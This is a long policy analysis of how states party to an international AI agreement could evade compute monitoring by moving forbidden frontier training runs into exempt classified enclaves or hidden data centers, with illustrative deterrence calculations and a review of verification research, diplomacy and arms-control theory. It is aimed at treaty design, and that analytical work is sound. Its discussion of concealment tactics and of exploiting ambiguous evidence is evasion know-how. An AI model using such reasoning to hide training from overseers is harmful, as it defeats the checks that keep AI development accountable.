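# Moving frontier AI training into classified computers to escape compute monitoring

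## Compute monitoring and the classified computers it leaves out

Compute monitoring is a proposed way to enforce limits on artificial intelligence (AI) development. Governments would track the specialised chips on which developers train and run AI models, and would check what those chips are doing. Researchers call the chips and the processing they perform "compute". Armed forces and intelligence agencies also hold such chips, in buildings that foreign inspectors may not enter. If an international agreement exempts those chips from checks, each signatory can use them for the training it has promised not to do.

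### Training, inference and the count of operations

A current AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. In training, a developer runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, without changing the weights. The same chips can do both, so a ministry that buys chips for a classified computer to run an existing model on secret documents has also bought some capacity to train a new one.

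The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Stocks of chips are usually measured in H100-equivalents, after a chip from the US company Nvidia that performs about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision used for training. The number of chips a run needs is its total FLOP divided by the product of one chip's peak speed, the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, and the number of seconds available. At half its peak speed, a single H100 would need about 64 years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, and finishing in ninety days would take about 260 of them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at roughly 10^25 FLOP, which would take about 2,600 chips ninety days on the same assumptions.

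Compute monitoring focuses on chips because they are harder to hide than algorithms or datasets, which anyone can copy with little trace. Thousands of AI chips are expensive, come from a concentrated supply chain, use a lot of power and give off heat that an infrared satellite camera may detect.

### How monitoring would work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one detailed proposal for restricting AI training. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Under the proposal, a coalition led by the US and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and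 allow smaller runs without restriction. In the rest of this report, a "restricted run" is one that an agreement forbids, or allows only if the developer declares it and accepts monitoring.

Some existing models were trained with more computation than the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. They set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and because better algorithms and data keep increasing what a given number of operations can achieve. But a low limit also means that a site that escapes checks could exceed it with relatively few chips. At the 2025 price they give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the 260 chips for a forbidden ninety-day run would cost around $8 million, a small purchase for a defence ministry.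 A run that rivals the leading companies' models would cost far more.

Enforcement begins with finding the chips. Intelligence services and police in the member states would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power-consumption data, whistleblower tips and challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site that another party suspects. New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. The draft prohibits keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside monitored facilities, which in effect obliges every larger cluster to register. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the chip limit protects the ban fairly well. It protects the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP rather poorly, because the same chips would pass it in about two weeks.

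Inspectors must then establish what the registered chips are doing, beginning with whether they are running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to settle this eventually. Until engineers have developed them, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the hardware. A commercial cloud company could probably accept that, but an intelligence agency would have to let a foreign official near the machines that process its secrets, so governments can be expected to ask for an exemption from this requirement.

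The technical methods are less ready than the outline may suggest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent layers of checking. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to them (taps on the data passing between chips, and sensors for quantities such as power), and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the first three layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers that depend on people need less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. Wasil and colleagues say that readings of a data center's power use may reveal only large violations, because converting power into FLOP is still imprecise.

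These questions arise even if an agreement bans nothing. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that future frontier models must be tested, before large-scale deployment, for whether they widen access to weapons of mass destruction. Checking compliance still requires knowing which models, data and code a large cluster has been running. Exempting classified computers would therefore open the same gap in a mild agreement as in a strict one, though a state would have less to gain by using it.

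### Three ways to break a limit

Monitored compute means chips whose location and use inspectors check under an agreement. An enclave is a classified military or intelligence computing site, government-owned or run by a contractor, that outsiders may not enter freely. Exempt compute means chips in enclaves that the agreement excuses from checks on how the state uses them.

A state could cheat on monitored compute itself by running training that it has not declared or has declared as inference. Inspectors know the building and the chips in it, and they must detect when the chips' work differs from what the state declared. The network taps and power sensors in the RAND paper serve this purpose.

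A state could also build a hidden site, a data center whose existence it conceals, which the other parties would have to find. Wasil and colleagues list ways they might do this without the state's cooperation, including satellite images, customs records, financial intelligence and signs of unexplained power consumption. They also list countermeasures, such as putting the site underground or pumping its heat into a large body of water. A hidden site above the permitted size is a violation from the day it opens, regardless of what its chips compute.

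The problem with classified computers is that a government could use an exempt enclave for prohibited training. The agreement permits the site and its secrecy, so only the computation breaks the rule, and the other parties gave up their right to check it when they granted the exemption. A satellite photograph of the cooling plant doesn't prove a violation, because the government can reply that the building is a lawful military computer. High power consumption proves little more, since an enclave full of chips running inference also uses a lot of power.

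Neither of the two main surveys of verification treats exempt classified computers as a separate category, at least in its basic scheme. Wasil and colleagues distinguish unauthorised training runs from unauthorised data centers. Baker and colleagues ask whether declared uses comply with the rules, whether the use of known data centers is fully accounted for, and whether anyone has hidden data centers. An exempt enclave is a known data center whose operator does not have to account for its use. It undercuts what Scher and colleagues call a key aim of their agreement, which is to assure the parties that none of them is running a secret project to advance AI capabilities.

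Whether a secret military data center counts as an enclave or a hidden site depends on how negotiators word the exemption. If states must declare where their enclaves are, an undeclared one is a hidden site and violates the agreement. The same data center is lawful if the agreement exempts all classified compute. A broad exemption therefore shelters some chips from inspection and also weakens the search for hidden sites, because a state caught with one can say that it belongs to the army.

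### The diplomatic position in December 2026

No binding international agreement to monitor compute appears to be in force as of early December 2026. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not exist. The closest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue between the United States and China, whose agenda has so far been much narrower.

The dialogue grew out of trade talks. The two sides held a first session during their latest round of economic consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement of 24 September carried in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping was then on a state visit to Washington, and at its close both governments announced that the exchange would continue. In the Chinese account, reported in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they would discuss the risks and benefits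 of AI, meet again in November and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House also promised a meeting by November, but used the Trump administration's name for the technology, "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The passages from the two official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) contain nothing about chips, training limits or inspection.

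On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing models and to create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Specialists who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought a notification mechanism was possible but did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

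Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out. In its own account, the Chinese foreign ministry referred to keeping AI under human control but named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Even as Bessent described it, the understanding concerns who authorises an operation and does not restrict what an army may train. At the same gathering, Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

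The next session of the dialogue was scheduled for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. As of early December, the press does not seem to have reported any results or even confirmed that the session took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

People inside the industry have also called for limits. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes an essay of 30 November in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, urged US lawmakers to give the government power to halt the development of models too powerful to contain easily. He also backed export bills, one of which would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad. Compute monitoring requires knowing where chips are, and the bill would help with this, but only for exported chips and through national law. Sam Altman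 and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called the same day for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Prominent Chinese advisers objected to slowing down. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, wanted to restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals, not AI development in general, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. The same report found the Chinese experts open to working with the United States on safety, which fits an incident channel better than a ceiling on training.

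No treaty is in force, so whoever drafts one still has to decide how to treat classified compute. One view is that the agreement should cover civilian chips and exclude classified compute. Another is that it should exempt classified enclaves, but only up to a cap on how much compute a state may keep exempt, and only if the state declares how many chips of each type each enclave holds. The strictest view is that there should be no exemption, and that military and intelligence chips should be subject to the same limits and checks on use as civilian ones.

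## Why a state would move a restricted training run into exempt compute

A government that has signed an agreement may later want a model that the agreement forbids it to train. Its civilian data centers have plenty of suitable chips, but inspectors know where those data centers are and check what they compute. The better those checks work, the more likely they are to expose a restricted run. Monitoring therefore gives the government a reason to look for chips that nobody checks, either at a hidden site or in a classified enclave that is exempt from inspection.

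### Concealing a building and concealing its use

A hidden site is itself a violation, so the state must keep the site's chip purchases, power supply and builders secret for as long as it operates, and one serious slip is enough to ruin the project.

In an enclave, the state has to conceal only what the chips are computing, and the staff are already used to secrecy. If another party becomes suspicious and asks to send inspectors, the state can refuse, as almost any intelligence agency would. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a ministry is using its enclave to cheat, and expects a guilty ministry to refuse inspection every time and an innocent one to refuse 95% of the time. A refusal should raise the observer's estimate only to about 10.5%.

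A researcher at MIRI, answering the objection that states would simply cheat on the institute's draft agreement, imagines leaders who see superintelligence as a threat to everyone's survival. These leaders would warn one another that a state unable to prove its compliance will lose its AI infrastructure, by force if necessary, which would make refusing inspectors very dangerous. But governments that thought this way would probably not have granted an exemption in the first place.

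### An illustrative calculation

A small model makes the comparison easier to follow. Its numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Let the restricted run be worth 100 to the state, and let detection cost the state 200 through sanctions, retaliation or the collapse of the agreement. Compliance counts as zero. Then:

Expected result = value of the run − cost of moving it − (chance of detection × cost of detection)

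| Where the state trains | Value of the run | Cost of moving | Chance of detection | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden site | 100 | 20 | 60% | −40 |
| Enclave, no cap | 100 | 10 | 20% | +50 |
| Enclave, with a cap | 20 | 10 | 20% | −30 |

On these assumptions, the state would comply rather than build a hidden site, but it would choose an uncapped enclave over complying. The enclave scores 90 points higher than the hidden site. The lower chance of detection accounts for 80 of those points, and the lower cost of moving the run matters little.

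Either better detection or a cap on exempt compute can remove the temptation. The state breaks even when the chance of detection in the enclave is 45%, and above that it does better by complying. A cap limits the enclave to a less valuable run. If it cuts the run's value to 20, the expected result is −30, even with detection as weak as before.

A tighter cap can therefore substitute for a higher chance of detection, and the rate of exchange depends on how much the state would lose if caught. Here, lowering the run's value by 10 deters the state as much as raising the chance of detection by five percentage points. Deterring a run worth 50 requires a 20% chance of detection, and deterring a run worth 20 requires only 5%. Negotiators who expect to learn little about what happens inside enclaves could compensate with a tight cap. But a cap limits the number of chips, and a patient state can run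 fewer chips for longer. The fall in the run's value from 100 to 20 assumes that this delay destroys most of the value.

The MIRI post distinguishes deterrence by denial, which stops an action from succeeding, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens penalties for it. A cap is a form of denial. Detection deters only through punishment, so its effect depends on whether other governments would respond. If the state lost 100 instead of 200 when detected, the enclave's break-even point would rise from 45% to 90%, and even the hidden site would become worthwhile, with an expected gain of 20. Ambiguous evidence could reduce the loss in this way, because governments may hesitate to impose sanctions when the accused state has a plausible military explanation.

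The formula also assumes that the state keeps the full value of the run even if others detect it, which is realistic only if detection comes after the model is finished. Wasil and colleagues want verification to give warning before a violator gains any meaningful advantage. If detection always came early enough to deprive the state of the run's value, the uncapped enclave's result would drop from +50 to +30, and its break-even point from 45% to 30%.

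Nobody has measured the chance of detection for either kind of site, and the available analogies support different estimates. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), the strongest widely used systems for checking nuclear treaties have had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious violations, though weaker predecessors missed some. That record would not include undetected violations, and those systems worked by checking the things that mattered, which an exemption prevents. Chip smuggling suggests a lower chance of detection. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many restricted chips reached China, assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of the diverted chips, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. The enclave's break-even point of 45% is well inside that range, so we cannot tell from this analogy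 whether a state would be tempted.

### How much compute a state could hide

Instead of using an enclave, a state could train at a hidden site, and several researchers have estimated how many chips it could conceal from an agreement. The MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but says nobody knows. About 260 chips are enough for a ninety-day run that MIRI's proposed limits would forbid, so even 10,000 could complete 38 such runs at once.

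AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published a more detailed estimate with *Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario in which the US and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario's supplement on covert projects considers a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips, beginning a year before the deal. It estimates with 80% confidence that the effort could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence of a violation. The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects, and it remains substantially uncertain.

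Summaries of the plan tend to give a single figure, such as the 98.5% of existing chips that the two governments locate in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The missing 1.5% is close to the top of the supplement's range, so it is better read as a pessimistic case than as the central estimate. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of about 200 million worldwide in early 2029. That is 0.25% of the total, but it equals the top of the MIRI researcher's range because the scenario assumes a much larger world stock than the researcher does.

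Smuggling is the closest thing to direct evidence of how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China in violation of US export controls by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This would be about a third of all the AI compute in China, so half a million hidden chips is a plausible number. The comparison is imperfect because the smugglers had to evade American controls, but selling the chips was legal once they were inside China. Under an agreement, the buyers would also have to hide from inspectors, although a government that organised the diversion would have far greater resources than a smuggler.

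All these estimates count concealed chips. Exempt chips would add to these totals, and a state could buy them openly. OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary that warrants some caution, reports that in May 2026 the US government approved a secret $9 billion package to help intelligence agencies acquire AI chips and infrastructure. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that sum would buy at most 288,000 of them, and fewer after paying for buildings and power. Even so, one lawful appropriation might supply as many chips as a large covert operation.

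A national effort could go much further. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get* calculates that the Manhattan Project's peak share of US national income would now be about $122 billion a year. At the price-performance Epoch uses, this would pay for roughly 2.7 million H100s. A site that large would probably be hard to hide, but if an agreement exempts all classified compute without a cap, a government could build one as a classified enclave without breaking any rule until it started a restricted run.

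The value of a covert training run depends on what everyone else is allowed to do, as well as on the number of chips. AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute makes a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. In the scenario, legal projects keep growing under supervision, and the covert project falls far behind them. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, it would take more than a decade before the hidden chips could produce a decisive advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, similarly argued in a podcast interview that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones (summarised in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

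In a reply during the discussion that followed the scenario's publication, AI Futures Project conceded that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain a good deal if other states had dismantled their chip industry. The strictest agreements, such as a full halt, therefore offer the largest reward for cheating, and an enclave that might be a minor problem under a mild agreement could be a serious one under a ban.

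### What it costs to work in secret

An enclave also makes the work harder, because only people with security clearances may enter and good researchers are scarce to begin with. The MIRI researcher's gut estimates are that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred critical to progress, and that without the top 500, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate. If these are roughly right, a secret project would struggle without some of those people, and outsiders might notice when the researchers stopped publishing or left their companies. This constraint will weaken as AI systems take over more of the research.

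Isolation from the internet slows down the people who are allowed in. Engineers can't simply download a new software library or dataset, and a supplier's technician may need an escort to look at a faulty machine. These delays add up because researchers learn mostly by running one experiment after another.

Money is another obstacle. A company that trains a large model can sell access to it to help pay for the next one. A government that keeps a model secret has to pay for everything from its budget, and it loses what it could have learned from millions of users. It can recover part of the value by using the model inside its own agencies, but wide use means more people know about the model.

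Leaks are probably the greatest danger to a secret training run. One participant in the Plan A discussion thought it more than 70% likely that espionage would uncover a covert project, and expected the other powers to bomb it. An enclave is less likely to leak than a hidden site because its staff already have clearances and face prison for talking. A leaker there would also have to show what the chips were computing, and fewer people know that than know the building exists.

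In the illustrative calculation, all these burdens would have to raise the cost of moving the run from 10 to 60 before the state no longer wanted to use an uncapped enclave. They might do so for a large project, but a secret project doesn't have to do all its own research. AI Futures Project expects algorithms to spread to covert projects even when chips do not. The MIRI researcher cites early evidence that developers tested about two-thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. A state could copy published methods, test its own ideas on a few chips, and save the enclave for full-scale training.

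Monitoring would obstruct full-scale training more than any other stage. Under MIRI's proposal, developers would report the code for any run above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors would look for techniques not on an approved list. A government with a new and forbidden algorithm could not test it on a large monitored cluster without revealing it to inspectors. An enclave would let it test the algorithm in secret. An enclave would also be easier to keep supplied than a hidden site. Chips wear out, after about five years by one commenter's estimate, and an enclave can order replacements from the manufacturer, while a hidden site must smuggle them in.

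### Decision and drift

This section has so far treated the state as a single person weighing costs and benefits. A president or a small committee might decide this way, knowing that the run is forbidden and accepting the risk. Governments also break rules without anyone deciding to, when agencies and contractors gradually move their work to wherever the rules are lighter.

A state could gradually move restricted training into exempt compute without setting out to evade monitoring. For example, an intelligence agency that wants a model to understand its secret files might train an existing model further in a classified enclave. The same work on civilian chips would require a declaration, an approval and perhaps an on-site inspector. Its contractor's engineers might then find that other projects also move faster in the enclave. A cluster of 260 H100s at half speed would pass MIRI's reporting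 threshold of 10^22 FLOP in less than a day, so the agency could exceed it routinely before anyone sought legal advice on whether the exemption covered training.

The reported $9 billion package shows that the motives can be ordinary. According to the OECD summary, a chip shortage had left the agencies dependent on models from Anthropic, which the government had officially blacklisted as a national security threat. An agency in that position has good reasons to want more chips, and perhaps its own model, even if it has no thought of escaping an agreement. Chips can also reach a defence establishment through channels that its own government may not fully track. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found restricted chips in multimillion-dollar contracts that went through uncredentialed companies. Most of the buyers were institutions with ties to the Chinese government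 and defence industry.

Penalties against the state do less to prevent drift than to prevent a deliberate breach. The whole country bears the penalties if the run is detected, while the contractor who moves the work saves a few months of paperwork and may never think about the treaty. Better internal rules would help prevent drift, such as requiring each agency to log its large training runs and a senior official to answer for them. These rules would do little to stop a deliberate breach, because a government that has decided to cheat can falsify the logs. The two cases may look identical from outside, and a state caught in a deliberate breach has a strong incentive to call it drift.

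### The fear that a rival will move first

A government might also use an enclave because it suspects that its rival already does. Neither side can inspect the other's exempt chips, so neither can rule this out. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, shows how people considering a government-run project can favor secrecy for defensive reasons. It covers how such a project might be owned, funded and protected against spies. It was written for a world without an agreement and does not propose evading one. According to Perrigo's article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the report found America's new data centers vulnerable to Chinese espionage and treated this as a danger to national security in an intensifying race. Harris and Harris say the unredacted version circulated inside the Trump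 White House.

If rivals can steal from private laboratories, a state has a natural reason to train its most important models in guarded buildings with vetted staff. Under an agreement that exempts classified compute, this would also hide the training from inspectors. The other side would see frontier work move into classified facilities, but could not tell whether the state was preventing theft or cheating, and might then do the same.

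Even trying to estimate what the rival could be doing may lead a state to do restricted training. The MIRI post discusses a "shadow" project, in which international authorities would train AI with about as many chips as a suspected covert project has, to learn how far that project could have got. The researcher has mixed feelings about this, partly because the shadow project might itself be dangerous. A defence ministry could easily use the same argument to justify a national version in its own enclave.

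The illustrative model can include this fear. Suppose a rival's secret run would cause the state a loss of 100, which the state could avoid by making a run of its own. If the state sees a 30% chance that the rival is cheating, the expected value of compliance falls from zero to −30. Strong detection may then fail to deter the state from cheating. With 60% detection and no cap, the enclave run also has an expected value of −30, so any greater suspicion makes cheating the better choice. A capped run also has an expected value of −30, but if the rival respects the same cap, its secret run might cause the state a loss of only 20. Compliance would then be the better choice even if the state were certain that the rival was cheating. Better detection would also reduce suspicion, provided that each side treated finding nothing as evidence that the other was complying.

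Fear of the technology could also deter a state from moving a restricted run. In the Plan A discussion, one participant argued that if the US and China were frightened enough of AI to sign such a deal, neither would want to attempt a covert project. Another replied that fear only determines where they set the limit, and that each could still gain power by going a little beyond it. The deterrent effect depends largely on how dangerous a small breach looks to the government considering it. Some models already in public use exceed MIRI's proposed ceiling, so a government that went slightly over it would have little reason to fear the result.

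## The case for leaving classified compute outside the agreement

One option is to monitor only civilian data centers and accept that a government might move training into classified ones. Supporters can argue that no major power will let foreign inspectors into its military computers, and that most of the training people worry about happens in civilian data centers.

The evidence that most frontier training happens in civilian data centers is indirect but fairly good. The best-known frontier models come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Outsiders can't count classified chips, but the reported shortage that left US intelligence agencies dependent on Anthropic suggests that their classified computers were not producing comparable models. An agreement limited to companies would therefore probably cover most frontier training today. After a few years it might cover much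 less, because governments would have a reason to move training onto classified computers.

The exclusion could be narrow or wide. A narrow exclusion would apply the limits on training everywhere but exempt classified computers from inspection. A wide one would exempt them from the agreement entirely, so a training run that would be illegal in a company's data center would be lawful in a ministry's classified one. A government that discovered such a run could not claim a breach.

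### The habit in existing law

Existing AI law favors the wide version. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has been in force since August 2024. Its Article 2(3), reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's web page *Article 2*, excludes AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, including private contractors. Negotiators settled this wording in the final stages of the talks between the EU institutions, according to a commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote other paragraphs of Article 2 this July but left the exclusion unchanged.

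The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law.

The AI Act mostly regulates products and their use, and the convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Neither is an arms control agreement in which rival states promise to limit their own power, so neither has to prevent a state from breaking such a promise in a military building. Their exclusions show what governments are used to, which matters in a negotiation, but they are poor evidence that an exclusion would work in a treaty on compute.

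The EU's stated reason for excluding military AI from its AI Act supports including classified compute in a treaty. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, which reproduces the Act's explanatory text, defence policy is subject to public international law, which is the more appropriate framework for regulating military AI. A treaty limiting AI training would be part of that law.

Copying the Act's wording into a compute agreement would also create a very large gap. The Act defines its exclusion by purpose, and an observer outside a data center cannot see what a computation is for. A company could do a restricted run on its ordinary commercial cluster under a defense contract and call the work military. The word "exclusively" would help a little, since a model that the company also sold to civilians would not qualify. But according to the Verfassungsblog commentary, national security is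 already hard to separate from public security in practice. Negotiators who wanted a narrow exclusion would do better to attach it to particular buildings.

### Why inspection can make a state less safe

A well-developed theory supports the claim that governments will refuse inspection. Rivals could often save money by agreeing to limit arms, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that states hold back because the access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses, which the other side could exploit in an arms race or a war. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain their reluctance, because a state could dispel that fear by opening its territory to inspectors.

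They formalise this in a model where one state may arm secretly and the other offers it a reward for not doing so. If the other state has only its own intelligence to rely on, a deal holds when the expected loss from cheating is at least as large as the expected gain. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the condition is:

[p + d × (1 − p)] × R ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, d is the chance that intelligence detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, R is the reward for complying, G is the gain from success, and c is the cost of trying. With invented values of 10% for p, 100 for R, 500 for G and 10 for c, the right side is 40, and intelligence must detect about 33% of unfinished efforts. If G doubles to 1,000 and R stays the same, the required detection rate rises to nearly 90%.

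The model also assumes that success becomes public at once, because a newly armed state wants to use its strength in bargaining. A government with a new AI model might prefer to keep using it secretly. If success stayed hidden, the first example would require about a 44% chance of detection instead of 33%. An unmonitored enclave is therefore easiest to tolerate when a secret run would bring only a modest gain.

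To raise the chance of detecting cheating, inspectors have to learn more about the site. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a deal with inspections must give inspectors enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected state. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. They expect the conflict to be worst at military sites, where there are other secrets near what the inspectors need to check. Enclaves are an extreme case because those secrets may be on the same chips the inspectors need to check, rather than in the next room, as they might be at a missile factory.

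The historical evidence covers Iraq after the Gulf War, the period between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, mostly at palaces and security offices where a visit could have helped the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. During the Cold War, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities at any time and place, then decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. A country that demands access to another's classified computers could easily decide that it cannot open its own.

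Coe and Vaynman's conclusion comes close to endorsing an exclusion, though they don't discuss AI. They defend the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They argue that Iran might not have accepted perfect transparency, and that less might have been enough. But an Iranian bomb would have needed nuclear material as well as explosives, and inspectors were monitoring the plants that could make the material. That weakens the comparison with AI, because a government with enough chips can carry out an entire training run inside an enclave.

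### Suspicion, access and more suspicion

Vaynman has developed the argument further with Tristan Volpe. They argue that arms control becomes harder when a technology's military uses look like its civilian ones, because inspectors then have to look more closely, and when the technology is deeply integrated into ordinary industry, because a close look then reveals more. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts their comparison of missile silos, which are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents.

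Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, places large AI clusters somewhere between the two. They are conspicuous industrial sites, but one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. An inspector checking only whether a training run stayed under a limit might also learn how fast the state can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. A classified cluster seems closer to the fermenter, since an outsider may recognise the building without knowing what its computers are running.

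Daley's example is a US-China agreement under which each side declares large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them. It is meant to reduce surprise while letting development continue. He thinks even this modest arrangement could set off a feedback loop. A government that fears espionage restricts the data it provides, so the other government becomes less certain that the first is complying. Politicians and officials who dislike the agreement then use this doubt to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

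AI analysis that can detect a forbidden training run may also extract secrets from data that looked harmless. For example, it might infer the pace of a laboratory's experiments from a series of compliance reports. The other side can also store the data and study it later with better systems. A cautious government has to assume that the other side will eventually extract any secrets in the data it hands over, so advances in AI that improve monitoring may also leave less room for agreement.

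Daley does not conclude that military computers should be excluded. He wants monitoring that reveals as little as possible beyond compliance, and joint tests of what each method detects and leaks, though he expects these measures only to slow the loop. Still, the loop is perhaps the best argument for an exclusion. A demand to inspect enclaves could start a dispute that also ends the parties' access to civilian data centers. Without that demand, that particular fear of espionage has no reason to arise.

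Excluding classified computers would still leave each government unsure whether the other was using them to train frontier models. A legislator who opposed the agreement could point to the uninspected computers and call it unverifiable. Both governments would have to decide beforehand how much uncertainty they can accept, and then defend that decision at home. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, treats this as a political judgment that technical evidence can inform but not settle. In the 1963 test-ban talks, for example, Washington asked for seven inspections a year and Moscow offered three.

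### Intelligence and the threat of sabotage

If inspectors stay out of enclaves, the other parties must rely on their own intelligence and on the fear of retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that a state would sabotage a rival's race toward AI dominance, because the state would be in danger whether the rival controlled the resulting AI or lost control of it. Each side would expect sabotage and hold back. The paper argues that the AI powers are already in this position, and that this deterrence requires no long treaty negotiations.

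The possible attacks escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. A rival could then move to open cyberattacks on a data center or its power plant, then physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to discuss these steps in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for something larger.

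Every step is harder against an enclave. Hendrycks and colleagues say that an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. Such a flaw is unlikely to be enough against vetted staff on an isolated network. An attack might still succeed, since the Stuxnet worm, their model for covert sabotage, reached a guarded Iranian enrichment plant that was cut off from the internet.

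The attacker must also know what it is attacking. A classified cluster that appears to be training a forbidden model might be analysing satellite images or providing warning of missile launches. Disabling it could look like an attempt to blind the armed forces before a war, whatever the two sides had agreed about the ladder. Bombing it would mean attacking another state's military, and some of the states with the most AI chips have nuclear weapons.

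This risk raises the confidence an attacker needs. Assuming the attack would succeed, sabotage makes sense only if the probability that the site holds a dangerous run, multiplied by the harm from that run, exceeds the harm from retaliation. Suppose the run would do 100 units of harm. If retaliation would do 10 units of harm for attacking a company's data center and 60 for attacking a military site, the attacker needs to be more than 10% sure in the first case and more than 60% sure in the second. In the earlier example, a refused inspection raised an observer's suspicion from 10% to about 10.5%, which would barely justify sabotaging the company and is far too low to justify attacking the enclave.

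The threat of sabotage is most believable against an enormous project. Leaders who thought a rival was about to gain permanent dominance might accept a risk of war, and the project would be hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data center takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, which gives rivals years to interfere. But nobody is likely to risk a war over a run slightly above a limit as low as MIRI's, so the threat may do little to prevent a series of smaller breaches.

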